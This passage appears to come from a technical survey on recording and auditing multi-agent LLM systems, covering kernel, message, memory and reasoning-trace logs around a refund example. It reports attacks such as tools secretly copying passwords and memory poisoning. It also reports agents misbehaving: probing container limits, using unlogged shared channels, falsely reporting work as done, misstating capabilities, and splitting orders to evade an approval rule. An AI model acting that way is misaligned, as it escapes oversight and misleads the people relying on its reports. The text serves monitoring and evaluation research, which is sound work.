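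*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks files in a similar way but does not try to recover the agent's purpose. It adds 0.2–3.5% to the running time. It records only successful file operations, which avoids false links but loses evidence of failed attempts, such as an agent trying to read a forbidden payroll file.

In a multi-agent system, kernel records may also fail to show which agent acted, because the kernel identifies processes and several agents may share one. King and colleagues avoided the same problem between sessions by running each session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own processes. They ran 30 sessions, three at a time, and none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log. Giving each agent its own container should separate agents in the same way, though the study tested only single agents.

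### Combining application and kernel records

King and colleagues also measured what kernel records add. They collected 4,047 sessions, some of which included attacks, and gave ten detection programs the application records (prompts, tool descriptions and transcripts), the kernel records, or both. They scored each program by how well it ranked attacks above harmless sessions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

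| Attack | Application records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies passwords into a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| An attacker manipulates references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| An attacker steers the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

These figures are averages over the ten detectors. The password theft never appears in the transcript, while the manipulated references change only text and leave little trace in the kernel records. On a family of attacks absent from their training data, seven of the ten detectors did best with transcripts and kernel records together, and three with kernel records alone.

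The labels could favour the detectors, because a session counted as an attack only if the attack left a recognisable sign in the records. King and colleagues checked this for seven detectors by adding sessions in which the agent had used the tampered material without leaving such a sign. The detectors' scores rose by at most 0.010 and fell by at most 0.045.

For the refund system, the scaffold's log and a gateway's log are probably the most useful pair, because the error happened between the agent and the payment provider. Kernel records matter more when agents run code or use tools from unknown developers. With two independent logs, evaluators can also estimate how many calls appear in neither.

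### A million tool calls from real use

Model providers can also observe agents' actions, because their customers' agents request tool calls through the provider's API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 such calls. Claude read each call with its surrounding context and estimated how risky the call was and how independently the agent was acting.

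Almost half the calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, but this is an upper bound because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These are records of requested calls, and the customers' own software decides what to execute. Anthropic therefore could not determine whether the financial trades in the sample took place, or reliably tell real use from tests. Some of the riskiest calls looked like security evaluations. A human may also have reviewed an action later, where the provider could not see it.

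The provider also had no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions. In the refund example, this would hide the error completely, because each of the two calls requests an $80 refund on an $80 order and looks correct by itself. The sampling also affects the percentages, since an agent that makes a thousand calls counts a thousand times as much as an agent that makes one.

Anthropic can link requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, into whole sessions, which lets it measure patterns that can't be calculated from isolated calls. It found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it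 more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These data cover only one product, used overwhelmingly for programming.

### What actions leave open

Even a complete record of actions doesn't establish intent. The second refund would look the same whether the payments agent had mistaken the planner's message for a new request or an attacker had instructed it to move money out of the company. Bao and colleagues make the same point about scheduled scripts, which are harmful or harmless depending on what the user asked for.

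A tool call's arguments also don't show what the agent knew when it made the call. An investigator would need a copy of the agent's input context to determine that. The false reports of completion in Li's experiment also raise the question of what the agent knew. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to suspect a duplicate. An agent that sent a request again after a timeout, without checking whether the first had gone through, had less excuse, but its final report might read the same.

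Actions that an agent considered and rejected are the hardest to recover. Suppose the payments agent had stopped after the timeout, and the customer had received $80 once. The agent might have decided that a second attempt was too risky, or it might have failed to notice the timeout. If it had looked up the order before stopping, the log would contain that call, which would support the first explanation. If it had decided without calling a tool, there would be no action to record. The choice may still appear in the agent's reasoning trace, which is one reason researchers compare monitors that read only actions with monitors that also read the reasoning.

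## Records of messages between agents

In the refund example, the ledger and the tool-call log contain both refunds, but not the planner's requests for them. To find out why the planner asked twice, an investigator needs the messages between the agents.

### The fields of a message record

A useful message record contains the text, the sender, every recipient, the time, the run and the channel. It also needs an identifier for the message and, if the message is a reply, the identifier of the message it answers. Without the second identifier, if a planner sends two requests and receives one confirmation, an investigator has to guess which request was confirmed.

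Many tools store less because they use a format designed for a chat between one person and one model. *Message Tracing*, a guide to the agent-testing program MASEval, describes such a format. Each message has a role (user, assistant, system or tool), its content and any tool calls, and the program stores a separate conversation for each agent. The format has no field for the sender or recipient, so the planner's request would probably appear in the payments agent's conversation under the role "user", as a human's request would. MASEval's suggested settings for production also leave out timestamps, which makes it hard to order messages across two agents' conversations.

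### Sent, delivered, placed in context, acted on

Logs often have one entry per message, but four separate events lie between the sender's decision to write and any effect on the recipient.

| Event | What happens | The planner's second request |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The sender's scaffold passes the message on | The planner, which has no confirmation, asks again at step 4 |
| Delivered | The message reaches the recipient's queue | The request reaches the payments agent's queue |
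| Placed in the input context | The recipient's scaffold adds the message to the model's next input | The model receives the request, but its input lacks the first refund call |
| Acted on | The recipient does something because of the message | The payments agent calls the refund tool at step 5 |

The second request passed through all four events, so communication would appear to have worked in a log of deliveries. The fault was in the context the model received with the message. If the first request had been lost, sending the second would have been right. A log of sent messages would contain the same two entries in either case.

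Identifying the fourth event always involves some inference, because an action that follows a message may have another cause. The other three occur in software, which can log them.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which the agents worked for different people or organisations. The agents used recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each ran in its own container and could officially reach the others only through a message hub. Sending a message and waiting for a reply were separate tool calls, so a sender could carry on at once or wait up to a time limit. Lead agents routinely submitted the finished work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Counting sent messages would therefore overstate how much these leads consulted their colleagues.

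In other runs, the message arrived but did not change what the receiving agent did. One agent had private instructions to blame a decoy address for a security breach. Another agent sent it proof of the attacker's real address, but it still reported the decoy. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway.

### The MAST study

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a list of 14 failure modes, called MAST, from the traces of multi-agent systems. They worked in four steps:

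1. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems that write programs or solve maths problems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines. The experts started without a list of failures and continued until new traces produced no new kinds.
2. Three annotators independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three such rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure of agreement discounts matches that would occur by chance, and 1 is perfect.
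3. OpenAI's model o1 received the definitions and some labelled examples. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct.
4. The model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems.

The kappa of 0.88 comes from people who had just rewritten the definitions together. When human annotators applied the finished definitions to two systems that had not been used to develop them, the kappa was 0.79, which is probably a better guide to how the list works elsewhere.

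| Category | Failure modes and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising that the task is complete 12.4%; disobeying the task's requirements 11.8%; losing context 2.8%; disobeying an assigned role 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; assuming instead of asking 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% | 32.4% |
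| Task verification | Incorrect checks 9.1%; missing or incomplete checks 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all the failures found, not of runs. The most common failure under misalignment between agents, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own action, which an investigator can't find from messages alone. Withheld information and ignored input together make up less than 3%.

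Withholding may be more common than that, because it is hard to detect. In one trace, a phone agent knew that a login required a username in a certain format but did not tell the supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and its logins kept failing. The missing fact doesn't appear in the messages, so an annotator has to find it in the phone agent's own transcript. Cemri and colleagues add that a recipient may seem uninformed because the sender withheld information, the recipient ignored it, or it dropped out of the recipient's context. An investigator could tell these causes apart with separate records of the four events.

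MAST has changed as its collection of traces grew. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version with five systems and 150 tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories, from just over 200 traces. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference has more than 1,600 traces. Misalignment fell from about 37% to 32%, but the mix of systems also changed, so the fall doesn't mean that agents had learned to communicate better. Almost half of the larger collection comes from two programs for writing software, ChatDev and MetaGPT, and the traces come from old models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A December post by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), with IBM Research, applies the categories to ITBench, a benchmark of IT tasks such as handling outages.

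The labels are most useful when they lead to a change that someone can test. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive agent's consent. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final decision and reported a 9.4% increase in the success rate.

### Loops, false agreement and errors that spread

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that some agents kept asking for the same item after another agent had replied that it was unavailable. In teams that gained new members over time, the agents sometimes got stuck in an endless loop of enquiries, and none of them submitted any work.

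The researchers also traced errors from one agent to the next. One agent could fetch web pages with a script, but told the others that it had no web access because its browser tool was off. The others accepted this and stopped trying. In the whole collection, the researchers found no case of an agent refetching a document or repeating a query to check another agent's factual claim. They relied partly on automatic labelling and may have missed some cases, but such checks must have been rare. Several messages that agree may therefore all repeat one unchecked claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading quotations sent by another agent, without opening any of the four pages.

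Agents can fail by agreeing on a wrong answer, but an error in one of their messages is weak evidence that the run will fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates in which groups of open-weight models discussed questions with known answers. It compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets of debates, at 35%, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind.

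The failed debates differed from the successful ones in how the group handled its errors. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. A persistently wrong framing of the question appeared in 60% and 8%, respectively, though part of that gap follows from the definition, since a group that never corrects its framing will usually answer wrongly. Agents that began with the correct answer but were in the minority changed the group's answer in about 6% of debates and failed to change it in 13.5%.

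The wording of a message can also make an agent seem more persuaded than it is. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found that, averaged over many conversations, models' behaviour showed agreement before their internal representations did.

### Communication graphs

A lot can be computed without reading any messages. In a communication graph, each agent is a point, and an arrow from agent *i* to agent *j* carries the number of messages *i* sent to *j*, written w_ij. The number of messages that agent *i* sent or received is

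d_i = Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji)

Suppose the payments agent confirms the second refund to the planner. The run then has five messages: one each way between the planner and the lookup agent, two from the planner to the payments agent, and one back. The planner is the hub because it takes part in all five, while the payments agent takes part in three and the lookup agent in two. The graph also shows that the payments agent received two requests but sent only one reply, so the exchange between it and the planner is worth checking.

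An evaluator can also use message timestamps to find how long replies take, which requests went unanswered, and which pairs of agents message each other repeatedly without contacting anyone else. Microsoft's *Observability* (2025) recommends tracking such message flows and their bottlenecks.

Shekkizhar and colleagues used software to tag structural events, such as which agents a lead agent contacted and whether it submitted its work with a request still open. The tags revealed lead agents that contacted nobody, a failure that leaves no text to read. Whether a lead made contact depended mostly on the task's wording. If the task named the agent that held a missing document, the lead usually wrote to that agent. Otherwise, the lead often worked without the document.

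Other failures appear only in the content of messages. An agent on an antitrust case wrote that an expert's report was "not provided", but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. In a contract dispute, a supplier and its customer filed the same settlement of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome. The supplier's agent scored only four out of ten for conduct, because its messages had disclosed the confidential cause of a service failure. Content also helps distinguish loops from progress, since a programmer agent and a reviewer agent that exchange twenty messages may be fixing twenty bugs or repeating one complaint.

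Pitre and colleagues tested an approach between the two. They trained a small statistical model on 304 debates to predict whether an error would begin in the next round. The model used the agents' answers, changes of answer and stated confidence, but no message text. It scored 0.75 for premature consensus, 0.78 for failure to recover after a disagreement and 0.96 for failure to recover after an agent had answered "unknown", where chance would give 0.5. An LLM judge scored 0.57, 0.58 and 0.79 respectively. The method depends on agents stating an answer in a fixed form every round, which they do in a debate but seldom in office work.

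### Measuring influence

A graph shows that one agent wrote to another, but not whether the recipient behaved differently as a result. One way to estimate this is transfer entropy:

TE(A→B) = I(A_t ; B_{t+1} | B_t)

Here A_t is what agent A does in round *t*, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. The vertical bar means "given". The formula measures how much A's current behaviour helps predict B's next behaviour once B's current behaviour is known. If A votes yes or no at random each round, and B copies that vote one round later, the transfer entropy is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no vote can carry. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) adapts the measure to text by using language models to quantify how meaning passes between speakers.

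Agents can also affect an outcome jointly. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out a method that splits the information two agents carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(A, B ; Y) = Red + Un_A + Un_B + Syn

Redundant information (Red) is available from either agent alone, unique information (Un) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. For example, if A and B each toss a coin and Y is whether the results match, knowing one toss doesn't help predict Y, but knowing both determines it. The data supply only three equations for the four unknowns (Red, Syn and one Un for each agent), so researchers have to choose a definition for one of them, and different definitions can give different results. The number of parts also grows so fast with the number of agents that the full calculation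 becomes impractical for six or more.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these ideas to a guessing game. Ten agents, all running GPT-4.1, each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many players there are. If all ten react the same way, the sum swings back and forth around the target, so the group does better when its members react differently.

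One of Riedl's tests uses this score:

S = I(V_t ; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t} ; V_{t+1})

V_t is the group's error in round *t*, and X_{k,t} is agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for the size of the target. The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next one, and the sum subtracts what each agent's guess predicts on its own. A positive score means that the group's error carries predictive information that the individual guesses, taken one at a time, do not. The score can miss coordination when the agents all carry the same information, because the formula subtracts that information ten times, once for each agent.

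Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different invented personality for each agent, and personalities plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. After correction for bias, the score was above zero in all three conditions. This result comes from pooling the groups. Only about 3.5% of them passed the usual 5% significance test individually, no more than chance would produce. The guesses of three agents taken together reliably helped predict the group's next error only in the third condition. The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

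These agents sent each other no messages. They had the same model, nearly the same instructions and the same feedback, and Riedl explains their coordination as a response to the shared feedback. He claims no causal direction beyond the order in time. In a team that does exchange messages, shared feedback could also produce a positive score, so the score would not show that the messages had any influence.

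Transfer entropy has the same weakness. If A and B never communicate but both copy their votes from the same bulletin, and B reads it one round after A, the transfer entropy from A to B is again 1 bit. A shared prompt or model can have the same effect. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents built on one model that consistently misreads a certain phrase. All five miss the fraud and report high confidence, and a reader of the log could easily conclude that they had persuaded one another. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture and distinguish it from conformity, in which agents adopt each other's errors as they interact.

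Riedl compared the real data with shuffled versions, including one that shifted each agent's guesses in time relative to the others'. This rules out chance and the habits of individual agents as explanations, but the shift also breaks any link caused by shared feedback, so the test can't distinguish shared feedback from influence between agents. Comparing how the same model writes with different partners is more informative. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measured how a model wrote with a given partner and subtracted how it wrote with a copy of itself. Claude Haiku, for instance, strongly affected its partners' use of bold type and of phrases that end a conversation.

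The most direct way to test a message's effect is to remove the message. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) deleted another agent's message from the model's input, or blocked the model's attention to it, and measured how much of the message's effect disappeared. This works even when the agents are copies of one model, because the model stays the same whether or not it can use the message. An investigator could test the planner's second request this way by replaying step 5 with and without it.

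### Channels outside the log

A message log covers declared channels, the routes that developers set up for agents to communicate and that their software records. An undeclared channel is any other route from one agent's output to another's input, such as a file, calendar, ticket or shared memory.

Reid and colleagues describe an invented shop in which an inventory agent tries to keep products in stock and a cash-flow agent tries to avoid tying up money in unsold goods. The cash-flow agent delays orders for extra stock, so the inventory agent marks every order "critical". The cash-flow agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The conflict takes place entirely through the purchasing system, so the message log could be empty.

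An empty message log is poor evidence that agents acted independently, because they may have used a channel that wasn't logged. An evaluator can list everything that two agents can both read or change and treat each item as a possible channel, but the list may be incomplete. Some of Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents looked for ways around the limits of their containers, and in July 2026 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a shared channel that nobody had set up for them.

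Even a complete log doesn't show how the agents understood the words in it. In another example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid tells a public-relations agent that a substation is "stable". The grid agent means that the substation is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. The public-relations agent takes it to mean "fixed" and announces that residents may use power normally. Demand surges, and the substation fails again. Because the message was true, arrived and was acted on, an investigator who read it without the public announcement might see nothing wrong with it.

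## Records of memory and of the input each agent saw

How the payments agent acted on the planner's second request also depended on the rest of its input. A message log contains the request but not the instructions, memories and earlier tool results that the scaffold placed around it. To explain the second payment, an investigator needs a record of that input and of the memory the scaffold used to build part of it.

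### Four forms of information

| Form | What it holds | How long it lasts | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input context | Everything the model receives at one step | One step, though most of it usually returns in the next | The full text sent to the model |
| Persistent memory | Notes, facts and past runs that an agent can look up later | Across steps, and often across runs | Every write, read and deletion |
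| Shared memory | Entries that several agents can read or change | As long as the store exists | The same, plus the agent responsible each time |
| Summary of old context | A shorter text that replaces earlier steps when the input grows too long | Until another summary replaces it | The summary and the steps it replaced |

A model receives only its input context, so an entry in persistent or shared memory can't affect a step until the scaffold or a tool copies it into that context.

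*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It divides the classic kinds of memory into facts, user preferences, skills (instructions for a type of task) and records of past events, each with its own typical faults. For instance, facts go out of date, and an agent may apply a skill learned from one successful run where it doesn't fit. Agents that share memory can also lose track of who said what.

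Summaries are risky because they can read well but omit an essential detail. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing a history can remove the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even when the summary scores well on tests of overall recall. In the refund system, a summary such as "planner requested an $80 refund, no confirmation yet" would be accurate but omit that the payments agent had already called the refund tool.

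### Why the final memory store misleads

A copy of the memory store at the end of a run is easy to make, but it doesn't show what the agent knew at each step. Suppose the payments agent saves a note after each confirmed refund. The call at step 3 timed out, so the agent saved nothing. After step 5 it saved "refunded $80 on this order". An investigator who finds this note in the final copy could conclude that the agent knew about a refund and paid again anyway, but the agent actually wrote the note after the second payment. If an agent acts on an entry and then deletes it, an investigator could conclude from the final copy that the agent never had that information.

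An entry can also be in the memory store when it is needed and still never reach the model. *Generative Agents* (2023), an early simulation of a small town, has two examples. It ran 25 characters, each controlled by a language model, for two game days. Each character had a memory stream, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a timestamped log of everything the agent has perceived, done and thought. When a character had to act, the software selected memories by how recent, important and relevant they were.

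One character, Rajiv, had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but told an interviewer, "I haven't been following the election too closely". Another, Tom, remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party, because the software had retrieved his memory of the plan but not his memory of hearing about the party. The facts that Rajiv and Tom failed to recall were in their memory streams, so a copy of either stream would have made the character seem better informed than he was.

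The researchers also used the same simulation's complete memory log to measure how news spreads. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her party. After two game days, they asked all 25 agents about both. Whenever an agent claimed to know, they searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had heard the news, so that guesses and answers given out of politeness wouldn't count. Maginative's *Can Generative AI Simulate Human Behavior?* reports that 12 agents had heard about the party by the end.

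This check applied only to agents that answered "yes". Rajiv's answer suggests that some of the others may have had the news in memory but failed to retrieve it, so the interviews could understate how far it had spread. Agents that correctly answered "yes" could also invent details. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.

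### Writes, reads and deletions

To reconstruct what an agent could have known at a given step, an investigator needs the history of the memory store. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence and actions, recommends recording the time of each write, the agent that made it, the type of source, the supporting evidence, any transformation such as summarising, a confidence level and the update history. The record should also distinguish direct observations from the agent's inferences.

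The source of a memory entry matters because an agent hides it when it rewrites what it read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. The note later looks like the agent's own harmless memory, even if an attacker wrote the page. If agents share memory, another agent might then mistake the note for the first agent's finding.

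Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, designed a memory record that keeps this history. Its main fields are:

entry = (id, content, writer, h_src, h_ctx, trust, parents, weights, time, signature)

Here h_src is a hash of the original source data, and h_ctx is a hash of the prompt when the entry was written. The parents are the earlier memory entries from which the agent derived this one, and the weights estimate how strongly each parent influenced it. The signature links the entry to its writer and makes later changes detectable. A separate log is append-only, so a deletion adds a marker and leaves the earlier record in place.

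An investigator can use these fields to trace a suspicious note back through its parents to a web page. A valid signature doesn't make the content true, however. The hashes help confirm that a given text is the right one but can't recover a lost text, so someone also has to keep the source and the prompt.

A read record should contain the query, the items returned, their sources, and the system's ratings of how relevant and up to date they were. It should also identify the version of each item, because an agent may overwrite an entry after reading it. Searches that return nothing should be recorded too. If the payments agent had searched for earlier refunds and found none, an evaluator would interpret its second payment differently than if it had not searched.

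Information is difficult to delete because it spreads. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion should also cover summaries, search indexes, saved prompts and any entries derived from the original. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a record showing only the deletion would have supported Ash's claim that the names were gone, even though they were still in Ash's input.

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 200 with writing it, 88 with auditing it, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with undoing the effects of a bad entry. A work can be counted in more than one category, and the counts don't show whether the methods work.

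### Rebuilding the input context

Even a complete memory log covers only part of an agent's input, which also contains instructions, messages and tool results in a particular order. The safest method is to save the whole input at every step, as Chen and colleagues did. Many logging tools that record "inputs" save less than this. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues count a tool as recording inputs and results if it keeps, for example, the arguments and results of tool calls, which may be a small part of what the model received.

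Saving everything is expensive because each input repeats the previous one. If each of *n* steps adds *a* tokens, the full inputs add up to

a + 2a + 3a + … + na = a × n(n + 1) / 2

If an agent's input grows by 2,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, a log of the full input at every step holds 2,000 × 100 × 101 / 2 = 10.1 million tokens. A log of only the new tokens holds 200,000, about a fiftieth as many. At roughly four bytes per token, the full log takes up 40 megabytes for one agent in one run, and the smaller log takes up 0.8 megabytes. For 10,000 such runs a day, the daily totals are 400 gigabytes and 8 gigabytes.

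With a hash for each step, an investigator can rebuild the exact input from the additions:

1. Just before each call to the model, the scaffold saves the new text, d_t, and a hash of the complete input, h_t.
2. To recover the input at step *t*, the investigator joins the additions d_1, d_2, … , d_t in order.
3. The investigator computes the hash of the result and compares it with h_t. If the two match, the rebuilt text is almost certainly identical to the original, down to the last space. If they differ, something has changed, but the hash doesn't show what.

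A hash produced by the common SHA-256 method takes 32 bytes, so 100 of them add only about three kilobytes.

This works as long as the scaffold only adds text at the end. If it drops the oldest messages to shorten the input, the joined additions will contain text that the model no longer received. The log therefore has to record which messages the scaffold dropped, and when.

Running the summariser again may not reproduce the same summary, because a model usually writes it and the model's output is partly random. The scaffold therefore has to save the summary itself and record which steps it replaced. Even this may not be enough with Codex, because its compacted history includes an encrypted item that a user can store but can't read.

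Templates, the fixed text and formatting around the messages, can also change. If a developer rewords an instruction or an update reorders the list of tools, putting the old messages into the new template no longer reproduces the input the agent saw. The rebuilt input can also differ if the template inserts the current date at the top of each prompt. Saving each version of the template and the values the scaffold filled in solves this.

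In all these cases, the hash at least shows that the rebuilt input is wrong. Saving full copies at intervals makes recovery easier. In the example above, copies after steps 25, 50, 75 and 100 add 500,000 tokens, for a total of 700,000, or about 7% of the tokens needed to save every input. Another copy after each truncation or summary gives the investigator a new starting point. In a multi-agent system, the log can also store a document once and refer to it by its hash wherever it appears in an agent's input.

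The hash covers only what the scaffold sent, so it can't confirm any text that the provider's server adds, as OpenAI's does for Codex.

### How stored experience shapes later runs

Memory can carry an error from one run into many others, so a failure may originate in a run that ended weeks earlier. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents based mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about health records, one predicted a car's path in 2,000 driving situations, and one identified attacks in 1,200 samples of network traffic. Before each task, the software retrieved one to four similar past tasks and the agent's outputs for them as examples to follow.

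All strategies started from the same 100 or 180 examples. Xiong and colleagues then varied which finished tasks entered the memory:

| What entered the memory | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every finished task | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer closely enough | 39% | 51% | 63% |

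Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new in two cases and made almost no difference in the third. The best strategy simulates a careful human reviewer, but it relied on known answers, which a live service would not have.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following, which means that an agent tends to produce an output similar to a stored one when the new task closely resembles the stored task. Part of their evidence is that task similarity and output similarity rise together. However, they plotted running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and both averages can rise simply because the memory is growing.

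A further test on the driving agent is more convincing. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct ones, and the agent immediately did better. The gap between the two versions widened during the run when the memory stored every task, or every task that a language model approved. This is what one would expect if errors were producing further errors.

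Deletion helped when the researchers could judge entries accurately. They removed an entry if the agent had used it several times and the average result was poor. When they judged results against known answers, this rule raised accuracy on health records from 39% to 43%, and on network attacks from 63% to 68%. When a language model judged the results, the same rule cut accuracy on network attacks from 61% to 53%, probably by removing useful entries. Another rule deleted entries that the agent had seldom retrieved, so an investigator would need records of what the agent read to explain why such an entry had disappeared.

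*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) extends this work to lessons that an agent draws from its past runs. In one comparison, the agent wrote guidance for the current task and then either stored it for later or discarded it. The records of the runs stayed in memory in both cases.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
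| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

These are success rates on new tasks after ten rounds of learning. The authors suggest that an agent can relearn a wrong lesson after it has been deleted, because the software stores runs in which the agent followed the lesson, and the agent later draws the same lesson from those runs. To trace this, they propose labeling each run with the identifiers of the lessons in its input and keeping those identifiers after the lessons are deleted.

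Their evidence for this route is weaker than their evidence for discarding guidance. They flagged a lesson if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson can look harmful only because the software retrieves it for hard tasks. The paper gives no group sizes and acknowledges that nobody checked these totals against logs of individual events. That check would need the read and write records described above.

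### The missing entry in the refund example

The payments agent called the refund tool twice for the same order. Its input at step 5 lacked the first call and the timeout, so the request looked new and a refund was a reasonable response. Whatever left the first call out of the input therefore explains the second call. A log of outputs alone would omit this input and make the agent look careless.

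Chen and colleagues found that such inputs matter in practice, since their automated investigator named the correct failing step in about 30% of runs with them and 19% without. If the refund system also has a persistent memory, its records can narrow the cause further:

| What the records contain | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|
| No memory entry about the call at step 3 | The rule for what to save, which ignored calls without a known outcome |
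| An entry, but no read before step 5 | The procedure, which didn't require a look-up before a payment |
| A read that failed to return the entry | The search, or the wording of the entry |
| A read that returned the entry, but an input without it | The scaffold, which may have dropped the entry to save space |
| An input that contained the entry | The agent, which paid despite the record of an earlier attempt |

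The input at step 5 rules out the last row. It also shows that an instruction such as "never refund an order twice" would probably not have helped, because the agent couldn't tell that this was the second refund. An instruction to check the payment provider's ledger first might have helped.

### Presence, influence and privacy

If a fact is missing from an agent's input, the agent can't have read it there, although it might have guessed it or learned it in training. If the fact is present, the agent may still have ignored it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* states that no log, however detailed, establishes that an output depended on a particular memory. The survey therefore advises developers to keep step-level logs and spend the remaining budget on replay and human annotation rather than token-by-token records. For the refund system, an investigator could replay step 5 with and without the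 first call restored to the input.

These records also create privacy risks. Memory can hold a customer's address or medical details long after the task that needed them, and a log of full inputs may copy the same address a hundred times in one run. Ding and colleagues point out that a permanent record of where each entry came from makes it harder to honour a request for deletion, and they found no work that reconciles keeping such a record with deleting data. One option is to delete the text and keep only its hash, but anyone with the hash of something as short as a phone number could recover the number by trying every possibility.

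## Reasoning traces and agents' accounts of themselves

A copy of the payments agent's input at step 5 shows what information the agent could have used, but not how the agent used it. The agent's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, can provide some of that missing information. For example, if the agent had stopped after the timeout at step 3, a trace that read "a second attempt could pay the customer twice, so I'll wait" would suggest that it had noticed the risk and rejected a second call.

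A model produces its reasoning one token at a time, just as it produces an answer, and each new token depends partly on the ones before it. The trace therefore works as a scratchpad for calculations and plans that are too long for a single pass through the network. The model can also do part of the work inside the network without leaving any text. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces text that readers would associate with planning if a person had written it.

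### Raw, summarised and withheld reasoning

Dubois and colleagues note that evaluators have reasoning traces only for some models and setups. What they receive takes one of three forms:

| Form | What the evaluator receives | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The full text | Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1; monitoring by the provider itself |
| Summarised | A shorter account of the reasoning | Recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models |
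| Withheld | Nothing, or text that only the provider can decrypt | The encrypted reasoning in Codex |

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post that tested thirty models, had only summaries of the reasoning traces for all its GPT and Gemini models and for recent Claude models such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If a summary omits a step, an evaluator can't tell whether the full trace included it.

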